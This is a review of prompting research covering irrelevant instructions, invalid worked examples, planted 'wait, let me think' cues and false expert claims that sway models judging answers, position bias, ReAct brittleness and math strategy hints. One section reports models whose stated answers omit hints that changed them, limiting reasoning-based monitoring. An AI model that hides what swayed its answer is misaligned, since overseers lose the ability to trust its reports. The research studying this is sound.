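In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the pair. Some contained a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Others asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes too long when making stock. The models had to answer yes or no in every case.

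Models given 4 to 256 solved examples to learn from did as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Even without examples, T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written instructions, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a question about whether the text was grammatical. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. It scored 72% when the instruction was replaced with a complaint about the inflections of Middle English.

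The words the models had to use as answers mattered far more. One small model, ALBERT, scored 22.2 points lower after 32 examples when "no" stood for yes and "yes" for no. The models seem to have been able to identify the task from the sentence pairs and the yes-or-no format, without the instruction. But they did not ignore the instruction entirely, since T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind.

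Faulty worked examples also did little harm. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were then very difficult for language models. They rewrote the reasoning in each prompt's three worked examples so that it was invalid but still reached the correct answer. In one example, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018, so the date a year ago was 11/11/2018. Valid examples produced the highest average accuracy, but the invalid ones came close, and both did better than prompts without reasoning.

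While preparing the material, the team found mistakes in at least three of the original examples, which people had carefully written by hand. One claimed that −61 × −3 = 123 because its author had accidentally written −61 instead of −41. The original authors confirmed all three errors.

Wrong reasoning can reach a right answer, as in a logic task that asks for the value of "not (not not True)". The altered reasoning claims that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so two "not"s in a row become one. Applying this rule twice leaves "not True", which is False. That answer is right because removing two "not"s doesn't change the truth value, but the same rule would wrongly turn "not not True" into "not True". If Codex had been copying steps like these, it should have made many mistakes on new problems. More likely, it learned from the examples to write out its reasoning in a certain format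 and worked out the steps itself.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that invalid reasoning in the examples did little harm, with models scoring between 39 and 44 on five measures. They scored between 24 and 35 when the text of the steps no longer formed a coherent sequence, and between 29 and 40 when it was no longer relevant to the question. Placebo guidance also did little harm in ReAct, the method that alternates thoughts and actions.

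### Cues that favour a wrong answer

Unlike the prompts above, those tested by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* suggested a particular wrong answer to the problem. They asked 17 models to choose the better of two answers. Half of the test sets contained factual questions from subjects such as chemistry and history, and the rest contained pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference.

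In one experiment, Wang and colleagues always put the wrong answer after the right one and inserted a few words between them, such as "wait wait" or "Let me think." Although these words contain no argument, accuracy fell by 2 to 9 points on factual questions and by 10 to 15 points on the worst-affected preference sets. The reasoning model o1's accuracy on preferences fell from 79% to 65%. They suggest that in training data, a phrase like "wait, let me think" often comes before a corrected answer, so models learn to favor the answer that follows it. The phrase may also have made the first answer look doubtful. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the wrong answer was always second.

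Another experiment shuffled the answers and added a false argument for the wrong one at the end. The shortest version, a bare claim such as "Most experts agree B is correct", did the most damage. Longer arguments did less harm, and those full of phrases about reconsidering did the least, possibly because they reminded the model to check. On preference questions, reasoning models kept their original choice in only 40% of cases after reading the short claim. A model choosing at random between two options would repeat its choice 50% of the time, so randomness alone cannot explain the 40%.

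Reasoning models were not reliably more robust than ordinary ones. After the inserted phrases, ordinary models kept their original choices about 10 points more often than reasoning models did. With the false arguments, reasoning models were more robust on facts but less robust on preferences. A prompt telling models to value logical validity over surface cues, or to reconsider their judgment, raised accuracy on factual questions by up to 10 points. Such prompts had little effect on preferences, and asking for self-reflection sometimes lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 8 points. GPT-5 was among the most robust models tested.

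The order of answers can also be a misleading cue, even if nobody intended it. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right answer to every multiple-choice question in MMLU at A, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. A model unaffected by position would have a difference near zero.

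| Model | Direct solving | Five examples, answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The worked examples came from a published collection and contained no false statements. But five examples cannot be spread evenly over four answer letters, and Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread can add to a model's preference for certain positions. For the smallest Qwen model, moving the right answer from A to B lowered accuracy by 56.9 points. Answer-only examples barely affected the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Adding reasoning to the examples removed most of the effect in the other models, but it more than doubled GPT-5.2's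 difference compared with direct solving.

Li and colleagues also found that answer order had almost no effect on models in thinking mode, which seems to contradict the results on fake reasoning. The difference is probably that an answer's letter adds nothing to an argument, so its influence fades as the model works through the question, while a sentence about what experts believe can become part of the argument.

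### Small rules that cut the content

Some instructions make answers worse even though they are not misleading. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added short restrictions to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, banning such things as commas, bullet points or the word "the". A full answer is possible under any of these restrictions, but all seven models gave less thorough answers. In one case, banning commas cut an explanation by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 297.

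Judges who saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive on average, depending on the model and the judge. In a sample of 192 pairs, the restricted answers contained 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were restricted, also found that the restricted ones lost more information than readability.

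The models could write full answers under these rules. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the result without commas or "the", they kept 59% to 96% of the original length. When they followed the rules from the start, their answers were only 13% to 52% as long as the unrestricted ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the restriction interferes with how the model plans its answer. They also report that a simple statistical model could predict the answer's length from the language model's internal state before it wrote a word. This evidence is weaker because their data mixed restricted and unrestricted prompts, so a predictor that only detected the restriction would also have predicted a shorter answer.

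Training to follow instructions seems to cause the problem. The team tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral before and after that training. The restrictions changed comprehensiveness by −8%, +7% and −11% before it, and by −26%, −48% and −17% after it. Training on helpful replies may have taught the models a few standard ways to organize a good answer that a ban on common words or punctuation disrupts.

Ordinary style rules had similar effects. Telling Qwen to leave out opening phrases such as "Certainly!" made its answers 40% less comprehensive, and asking for a professional tone made them 20% less so. Someone writing a strategy prompt could easily include such a rule and might not notice the damage. When a judge scored Llama's answers one at a time, quality appeared to fall by only 3.5%, but when the same judge saw the answers in pairs, the drop was 23.4%. The experiment measured thoroughness, not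 correct reasoning. It also included no reasoning models and none of the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

### What separates the harmless cases

In the harmless cases, something else in the prompt still led to the right answer. Webson and Pavlick's models had the sentence pair and the choice between yes and no. Codex had correct answers in all its examples and a new problem it could solve by its own method. The bad guidance described the task unreliably, but the models could recognize the task without it. In the experiments on fake reasoning, the task was clear, and the bad guidance was about which answer to choose. It did the most damage on questions about preferences, where the model had no calculation or fact to check the suggestion against.

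The position of irrelevant text also seems to matter. The remark about bonito flakes did no harm between the two sentences of a question. In Kojima and colleagues' test, the phrase about the earth being round came at the start of the model's answer and roughly halved accuracy. A model can ignore a stray sentence in a question, but it has to continue from the opening of its own answer. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

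The other important factor is how closely the model follows instructions. Bad advice may have done little harm in some of the early results because the models barely followed advice of any kind. T0++ had the broadest instruction training of the models Webson and Pavlick tested, and it was the only one whose results without examples differed significantly between proper instructions and every other kind. The word bans had little effect on models without instruction training, and OpenAI's warnings about conflicts concern models that it trained to follow prompts precisely. If this explanation is right, a prompt mistake that did not affect Codex in 2023 could well affect a newer model.

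### Whether the written reasoning reveals the influence

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to catch misleading guidance in a prompt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that the reasoning a model wrote after seeing invalid worked examples looked no different overall from the reasoning it wrote after seeing valid ones. When a cue has pushed a model toward an answer, the model's reasoning often mentions the cue, but not always.

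In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information hidden in the question's metadata. Young then counted how often the model acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that relied on consistency. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

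What the author learns depends heavily on whether they read the model's thinking or its answer. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in the models' thinking about 87.5% of the time, and in the answers that followed about 28.6% of the time. Young concludes that the models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers. More simply, an answer may summarize the reasoning and leave most of it out. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it decided the answer. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, and on hints about the user's opinion they agreed little more than chance would predict.

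Wang and colleagues read the thinking of two reasoning models whose prompts contained fake reasoning cues. In their examples, "wait wait" led to fewer expressions of doubt, and the models adopted the false arguments as their own. In one case, expressions of doubt fell from four to one while the model switched to the wrong answer. Someone reading that reasoning without the prompt would have seen a more confident argument and no sign of where it came from.

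This limits another of OpenAI's suggestions for GPT-6 Astra. If a skill file makes the model pause or depart from the user's request, the prompt can ask it to name the file, quote the instruction and explain how it applied. The author can then check the quotation against the file. But this works only when the model identifies the right instruction, and in a substantial share of cases Young's models did not mention the hint that had changed their answer. Removing the suspect instruction and running the same task again is a more dependable check.

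## Worked examples that help only on near-identical tasks

Invalid reasoning in a worked example often does no harm, so models must be using something else in the example. ReAct is useful for finding out what, because a tester can change the thoughts in its examples, the actions, or the task itself. Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati did this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They concluded that ReAct succeeds because its examples closely resemble the new task, and that the thoughts contribute little. A journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models and a test without any thoughts. The data support the claim about resemblance better than the claim about thoughts.

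### The household game

Both versions rely mainly on ALFWorld, the household text game where the player types commands to a robot. It has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning an object, heating one, cooling one, and examining one. The player has to go to a cabinet to find out what it contains, and the game returns "Nothing happens" after an invalid command.

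The ReAct prompt opens with a brief instruction, followed by two solved tasks of the same type as the new one. In one, the goal is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. When the bottle turns up, the example includes the thought "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." The game returns "OK" after a thought, and the next command follows.

The team ran two GPT-3.5 models on 134 tasks. To save money, they gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 60 tasks, ten of each type.

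### Changing the thoughts

Some of the changes concerned where the thoughts stand and others what they contain:

- *Thoughts first* gathers all the thoughts at the start of the example, before any action.
- *First, no names* does the same but writes "the object" instead of "spraybottle", and so on.
- *Placebo* uses a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- *Reversed* swaps the order of the sentences within each thought.
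- *Failed actions* adds two commands that don't work, and no longer points out what to do next.
- *Failures explained* also adds a thought about why a command failed, such as not holding the bottle.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The "no thoughts" column comes from examples that contain only the actions.

| Model | No thoughts | Original ReAct | Thoughts first | First, no names | Placebo | Reversed | Failed actions | Failures explained |
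|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4, older version | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4, newer version | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 30.0 |

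The older GPT-4 solved 14 of 60 tasks (23.3%) with the original prompt, 22 (36.6%) with placebo thoughts and 30 (50%) with failed actions. Compared with the original prompt, chance could explain the gain from placebo thoughts but probably not the gain from failed actions. Either way, the original thoughts did not help GPT-4.

Claude Opus is an exception to the general claim that content hardly matters. Placebo thoughts cut its success from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 tasks to 18. This drop is about as unlikely to be due to chance as GPT-4's gain from failed actions. Its success also fell to 30% when the thoughts explained failures, but fell only to 50% when the original thoughts all came first or had their sentences reversed. Claude seems to have used the information in the thoughts regardless of where it appeared.

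In the test without thoughts, the newer version of GPT-4 completed 70% of the tasks, compared with 26.7% when the examples contained both thoughts and actions. The failed-action examples also lacked guidance about what to do next, so GPT-4 may have improved because the thoughts were gone, without learning anything from the failures. In the original ReAct experiments on the same game, however, adding thoughts raised the success rate of Google's PaLM from 45% to 71%.

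The models often failed to act on their own thoughts. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct gave an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80% of the time. In one failed run, a model holding a pencil wrote that the first shelf was empty, so it needed to find another.

GPT-4o completed no tasks with any of the prompts because it added explanations to its commands, and the program running the game could not read commands in that form. On WebShop, a simulated online store and the other test in the journal version, no model exceeded 8% with any prompt, which leaves little room for differences. The published 95% intervals are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. They extend 9.8 points on each side of a 50% score, which is correct for 100 tasks, but these two models attempted only 60, for which the figure is 12.7.

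### Changing the tasks in the examples

The other changes kept the thoughts but made the solved tasks less like the new one. One replaced object and place names in the examples with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", while the game kept the original names. Another gave the examples different goal locations and added some pointless repeated actions. The rest took one or both examples from another type of task, or supplied six examples, one for each type of task.

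| Model | Original ReAct | Synonyms | Changed goals | One example from another type | Both from another type | One of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (134 tasks) | 27.6 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct (134) | 50.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 | too long |
| GPT-4, older version (60) | 23.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, newer version (60) | 26.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
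| Claude 3 Opus (60) | 56.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 |

When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%, a drop too large to be sampling error. The smaller changes had less consistent effects. Synonyms reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to almost zero and probably hurt the newer GPT-4, but the drops for GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude were small enough to be chance. All the drops seen with changed goals were also small enough to be chance, although Bhambri and colleagues describe Claude as severely affected.

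One partial explanation for the collapse, unrelated to reasoning, is that the examples omitted a command the models needed. For cleaning tasks, the examples came from another task type and showed how to cool an object. The GPT models had no other guide to the game's commands, so their prompts never included the one for cleaning. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) found that listing the valid actions changes success on ALFWorld by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, so missing commands can matter a good deal.

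GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two. The task only required doing the same thing twice, with the same commands. Success also fell when the examples contained more than the task required. Heating an object involves putting it in a microwave, yet with heating examples the model's success at simply putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%. The 134 tasks include only about 22 of each type on average, so the second drop could be due to chance, but the first is too large for that.

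With one example of each of the six types, the models did about as well as with the original prompt, so one relevant example was enough even among five irrelevant ones. In this game, someone who knows all six types in advance can therefore write a single prompt that covers them, provided it fits in the model's context.

### Stacking blocks

ALFWorld hides information, so a model can fail because it doesn't know where the bottle is. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used a simpler setting called Blocksworld, where everything is visible. The model has to rearrange lettered blocks into given stacks, moving one at a time, and a program checks every move. The team wrote strategy prompts that ranged from general to narrow:

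- "Let's think step by step" applies to any problem.
- A *state-tracking* prompt suits any planning problem. Its examples state the position before each move, why the move is legal, and the position after it.
- A *general block* prompt suits any Blocksworld problem. Its examples take all the stacks apart, put every block on the table and rebuild from the bottom.
- A *single-stack* prompt covers only problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack.

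The general block method always works, though it can take up to twice as many moves as necessary. In one of the examples, C starts on A, and the goal is B on A on C. The first step is to move C to the table. The next is to find the bottom block of the goal, which is C because A must sit on C and B must sit on A. Then A goes on C, and B goes on A.

The team then tested all the prompts on 261 problems of the easiest kind, in which the blocks start on the table and the goal is to build one stack. All the prompts, even the narrowest, apply to these problems.

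| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solving | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| State-tracking | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| General block | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Single-stack | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Stechly and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the narrowest prompt comes near the best result. The general block prompt scored 8 points below the narrowest prompt with GPT-4 and 3.5 points below it with GPT-4 Turbo, and chance could explain both gaps. With Claude, the general block prompt scored 12.6 points higher. Accuracy was low when the prompt contained no method specific to blocks, but narrowing a block-specific method further did not consistently change accuracy.

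The evidence about stack size is stronger. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems called for stacks of 3 to 20. Accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew, even though the method is the same for 20 blocks as for three. The models did solve some problems with taller stacks than the examples showed. GPT-4 reached 59.3%, which would have required building many stacks taller than three blocks unless most of the test stacks were short.

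How well worked examples helped on longer problems depended on the task. Given worked examples for tracking coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo was perfect up to four flips and stayed above 90% accuracy until about 30. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, its accuracy fell to the level of direct solving as the list grew. Its wrong answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number, so the examples had taught it the form of an answer more reliably than the procedure for producing one.

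Long problems give a model more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy should fall with length even if the model uses the right method. To test this explanation, Stechly and colleagues used long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 basic calculations can occur in these expressions, and GPT-4 Turbo got all of them right when asked each one separately. It still failed on long expressions, and the team concludes that it had not learned the method. That conclusion goes a little too far, because simplifying an expression also means copying the rest of it correctly at each step. A 2% chance of a copying error at each step would reduce accuracy to 56% over 29 steps (0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.56), even if all the arithmetic were correct.

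### Copying the form or using the procedure

On a task almost identical to a worked example, a model can copy the example's wording, change a few names and get the right result without using the procedure it shows. Copying can fail when the task changes. If the example puts one object on a shelf and the new task requires two, a model that is copying will tend to stop after the first object instead of repeating the steps. Likewise, if a model copies "refrigerator" from an example but the game uses a different word, the game won't recognize the command.

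This explains why success can depend heavily on the task in the example and much less on the reasoning. It also fits *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which found, mainly on mathematics tasks, that with enough worked examples a model relies more on the prompt and less on habits from its training. But it doesn't explain why Claude did worse with placebo thoughts, or why GPT-4 succeeded with the general block method.

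Training on worked solutions can produce a similar pattern. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on math problems solved as short computer programs. They then changed only the numbers in the problems, so that the same program would still work. After training, Llama 3.1 8B behaved more consistently across versions of a problem, but changing the numbers still lowered its accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 14.4 before training. It also became more likely to get all the versions of a problem wrong. About 8% of the altered problems had incorrect answer keys, which explains some of the loss but not the lack of improvement.

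People learn from close examples too. Textbooks put a solved problem just before similar exercises, and a student who can't yet do the harder ones at the end of the chapter has still learned something. By that standard the tests may be too demanding, especially where the examples left out a command that the model needed. This objection is weaker for the two-object tasks, since few people who had seen one object put away would be unable to put away two. Even if the objection holds, whoever writes a prompt still has to supply a close example for every kind of task.

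### Close examples without the labour

An agent can collect its own worked examples. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, started a ReAct-style agent with a few human examples and saved the record of each task it completed successfully. At each decision, the agent retrieved the most similar passages from these records. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger gain than switching to the larger GPT-4o.

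Some saved successes were bad examples, because the agent had reached the goal in spite of poor decisions along the way. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each one by what happened when the agent used it:

Q = Σ(oᵢ × fᵢ) / Σfᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how many times the agent retrieved the example during that task. An example that the agent retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed one scores 3/4. Improving the collection by scoring and selection raised success to 93%.

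This supports the claim that resemblance matters, but it makes the dependence on close examples seem much less of a problem. The main burden Verma and colleagues identified was human effort, and here the agent collected nearly all the examples itself.

### What newer models do with examples

The best models have become much better at these planning problems. Corrêa (2025) reports in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on a set of planning problems that includes block-stacking in disguised wording. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the help of a multi-agent system, but GPT-5.4 did much worse without it.

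These studies measure how well models plan and don't repeat the comparison between general and narrow prompts. But a model that can already apply the procedure has less need of an example. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model identified the seven blocks on top of the one it needed and planned to clear them first, according to a summary of its thinking. ALFWorld prompts have also changed. The one in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes an instruction to think and then act, and lists the available actions at every turn, but contains no solved tasks.

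*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight worked examples with a bare instruction to reason step by step on mathematics problems, using models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The examples at first seemed to help on GSM8K, because the scoring program took the last number in a response as its answer, and models without examples often put the answer elsewhere. Once the scoring was corrected, the examples gave the stronger models no reliable benefit. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained a good deal from the examples.

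Even examples that closely resemble the test question can hurt models trained to reason. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open-weight reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's detailed solutions to the problems most similar to each test question, drawn from a collection of 114,000. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by about 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so individual results are noisy, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

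Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model copying from similar-looking problems and missing the useful part of the method. In one case, the example concerned pairs of neighbours, and the new problem asked for ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbours. This rule forbids choosing three chairs in a row, but the model solved a different problem, in which no two adjacent chairs can be chosen.

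Wang and colleagues' other illustration is weaker because the claim they call a misapplied shortcut is true. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After seeing an example in which two groups of digits each added up to about 18, the model decided that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because the total is even, and it can't be 22 because four digits would then have to add up to 29, and the largest four add up to only 26. The model may still have copied the claim without deriving it.

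The same examples helped when the model did not imitate them directly. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model first compares the example with the new problem, identifies which techniques carry over, and then solves the problem without the example in view, so the example works more like an abstract hint. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48%.

Results from late 2026 show how much the effect still depends on the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested small recent models by giving each one three of its own earlier successful solutions, chosen either at random or for similarity to the new problem. The table compares both ways of choosing examples with a step-by-step prompt that has no examples. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, MiddleMatch asks for the name between two others in a long list, and IFBench tests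 whether a model follows instructions.

| Model and test | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, MATH500 | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4, MATH500 | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3, MiddleMatch | 31.3% | 46.1% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 4, IFBench | 39.8% | 34.6% | 37.4% |

On the same mathematics problems, examples helped Gemma and severely hurt Ministral. Gemma often forgot to put its final answer in the required box, so part of its gain may come from seeing the right format. Ministral's large drop with similar examples looks like the copying that Wang and colleagues describe, but those examples came only from problems that the model had sometimes failed, so similarity may not be the whole cause. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the full solutions with short lessons that a model drew from attempts at such problems, Ministral scored 87.4%, the same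 as with no examples.

Close examples may help more in ALFWorld than in competition mathematics because they show which commands the game accepts and where objects tend to be, which the model may have no other way of knowing. A model with strong mathematical training already has methods for most competition problems, so an example mainly gives it a similar solution to copy. If this is right, examples should add little in a game-like setting where the prompt already explains the rules. Zhang and colleagues' results on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, are consistent with this. The prompt already stated the basic rules, and adding examples raised the three models' success by only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

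## Human problem-solving strategies given to models in competition mathematics

A model that sees a full solution to a similar problem may copy it and miss what is different about the new one. A short hint such as "count the cases you don't want and subtract" gives a method but leaves little to copy. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested such hints on competition problems, some taken from human solutions and others from model solutions. Both kinds helped on average, and human hints helped slightly more. But the benefit varied widely between problems and models, even when a hint was correct and relevant.

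### From solutions to hints

Liang and colleagues assembled HM-ReasoningBench, a set of competition problems, each with one human solution and one model solution. They give the total as 4,895, but their counts by subject and by difficulty both add up to 4,850. Combinatorics, number theory and algebra each make up about a quarter of the set, and geometry a fifth.

Liang and colleagues had a model read each solution and extract three to five strategies that would help with similar problems. They told it to list reusable techniques, such as "Apply inclusion-exclusion to count overlapping cases", and to leave out calculations specific to one problem. They then sorted the results into 30 standard strategies, including angle chasing (working out one angle after another), modular arithmetic (reasoning with remainders) and case analysis.

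The researchers tested a strategy by giving it to a model as the only hint on a problem and checking the answer, repeating this several times. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert mathematician and asked it to use the hint in its solution. In the direct-solving prompt, they asked for a step-by-step solution and gave no hints.

Their paper prints some of the hints for three problems:

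| Problem | A hint from a human solution | A hint from a model solution |
|---|---|---|
| Find the perimeter of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. | Use the circle's radius and diameter; the square's diagonal equals the diameter. | Recall the formula P = 4s. |
| Let f(n) be the number of ways to write n as an ordered sum of powers of 2. Find the smallest n above 2013 for which f(n) is odd. | Characterize when f(n) is odd (often n = 2ᵏ − 1). | Reduce f(n) to its parity. |
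| Find all functions with f(xy) = f(x)f(y) + f(f(x + y)). | Verify candidate functions by substitution. | Plug in special values, such as x = 0, to derive constraints. |

In the first problem, the human hint supplies the one idea the solver needs. The diagonal is 2, so the side length is √2 and the perimeter is 4√2. The solver can't use the formula in the model hint without knowing the side length.

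The third problem reverses this pattern. The human hint is to check candidate functions, but it includes no method for finding them, so it starts at a point that an expert would reach only after some work. The model hint provides a way to begin. Setting x = 0 gives f(0) = f(0)f(y) + f(f(y)), a first constraint on the way to the solutions f(x) = 0 and f(x) = x − 1.

The human hint for the second problem nearly gives away the answer, 2047, which is the first number of the form 2ᵏ − 1 above 2013. It is also written in the problem's notation, so it probably came from a solution to the same problem or a close copy. Liang and colleagues built their collection of hints only from problems they had set aside for training, which should prevent such leaks unless the two source collections contain near-duplicates.

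### Measuring whether a model can use a hint

A hint is useful only if the model can carry it out. Liang and colleagues call this *executability* and define it as a probability:

U(s | x; m, π) = P(success = 1 | x, s, m, π)

U is the chance that model m solves problem x when it receives strategy s as a hint under protocol π. The protocol consists of the prompt template, the randomness setting and the length limit. The same strategy can have a different executability when the problem, the model or the prompt around it changes.

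The team estimates this probability from repeated attempts. If the model succeeds in k of T attempts, the estimate is:

Ũ = (α + k) / (α + β + T)

The numbers α and β act like successes and failures counted before the first attempt. Setting both to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With 5 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate is (1 + 5) / (1 + 1 + 8) = 60%, slightly closer to one half than the raw success rate of 62.5%. The prior shifts the estimate more when there are fewer attempts. For example, one success in one attempt gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 100%.

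Liang and colleagues made only three attempts for each pair of problem and strategy, so the estimated success rate can take four values: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A strategy that works 30% of the time on a problem has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts and scoring 0.6 or more. When the team repeated part of the test with 10 and 20 attempts, the ranking of strategies stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89, and about 6% to 7% of pairs changed between usable and unusable.

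Part of the system learns from failed hints, which the paper defines as those with an estimate of 0.1 or lower. But the paper's other settings, three attempts and a uniform prior, can't produce an estimate below 0.2, so it is unclear how the team chose these failures.

Executability also measures how often a model succeeds with a hint, not how much the hint improves its success rate. If a model already solves an easy problem 95% of the time, almost any harmless hint for it will have a U near 0.95. This doesn't affect comparisons between hints for the same problem, but a strategy that appears mostly in easy problems can have a high average U without improving the model's results.

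### Common strategies and useful ones

Liang and colleagues mainly found that how often a strategy appears in correct solutions does not predict how well it works as guidance. A correct solution shows that its author could carry out the strategy, but another solver may not be able to. Human solvers tend to recognize structure early, for example by spotting a special configuration in a diagram or invoking a strong theorem. Models more often set up coordinates or eliminate variables by algebra. According to the team, smaller models have difficulty carrying out the human strategies reliably. They can carry out the algebraic ones more easily, but may lack an overall plan or take an inefficient route.

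*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* measures the mismatch by putting each strategy's frequency and executability on a common scale and averaging the differences between them. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap was 0.221. This shows that frequency and executability differ, but not that they are unrelated. Suppose four strategies have frequencies of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and executabilities of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The average gap is 0.2, yet the more common strategy is always the better hint. The paper's plain-language summary makes the weaker claim that a strategy from a successful solution is not always one that another model can use, which the evidence supports better.

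### Steps that experts leave out

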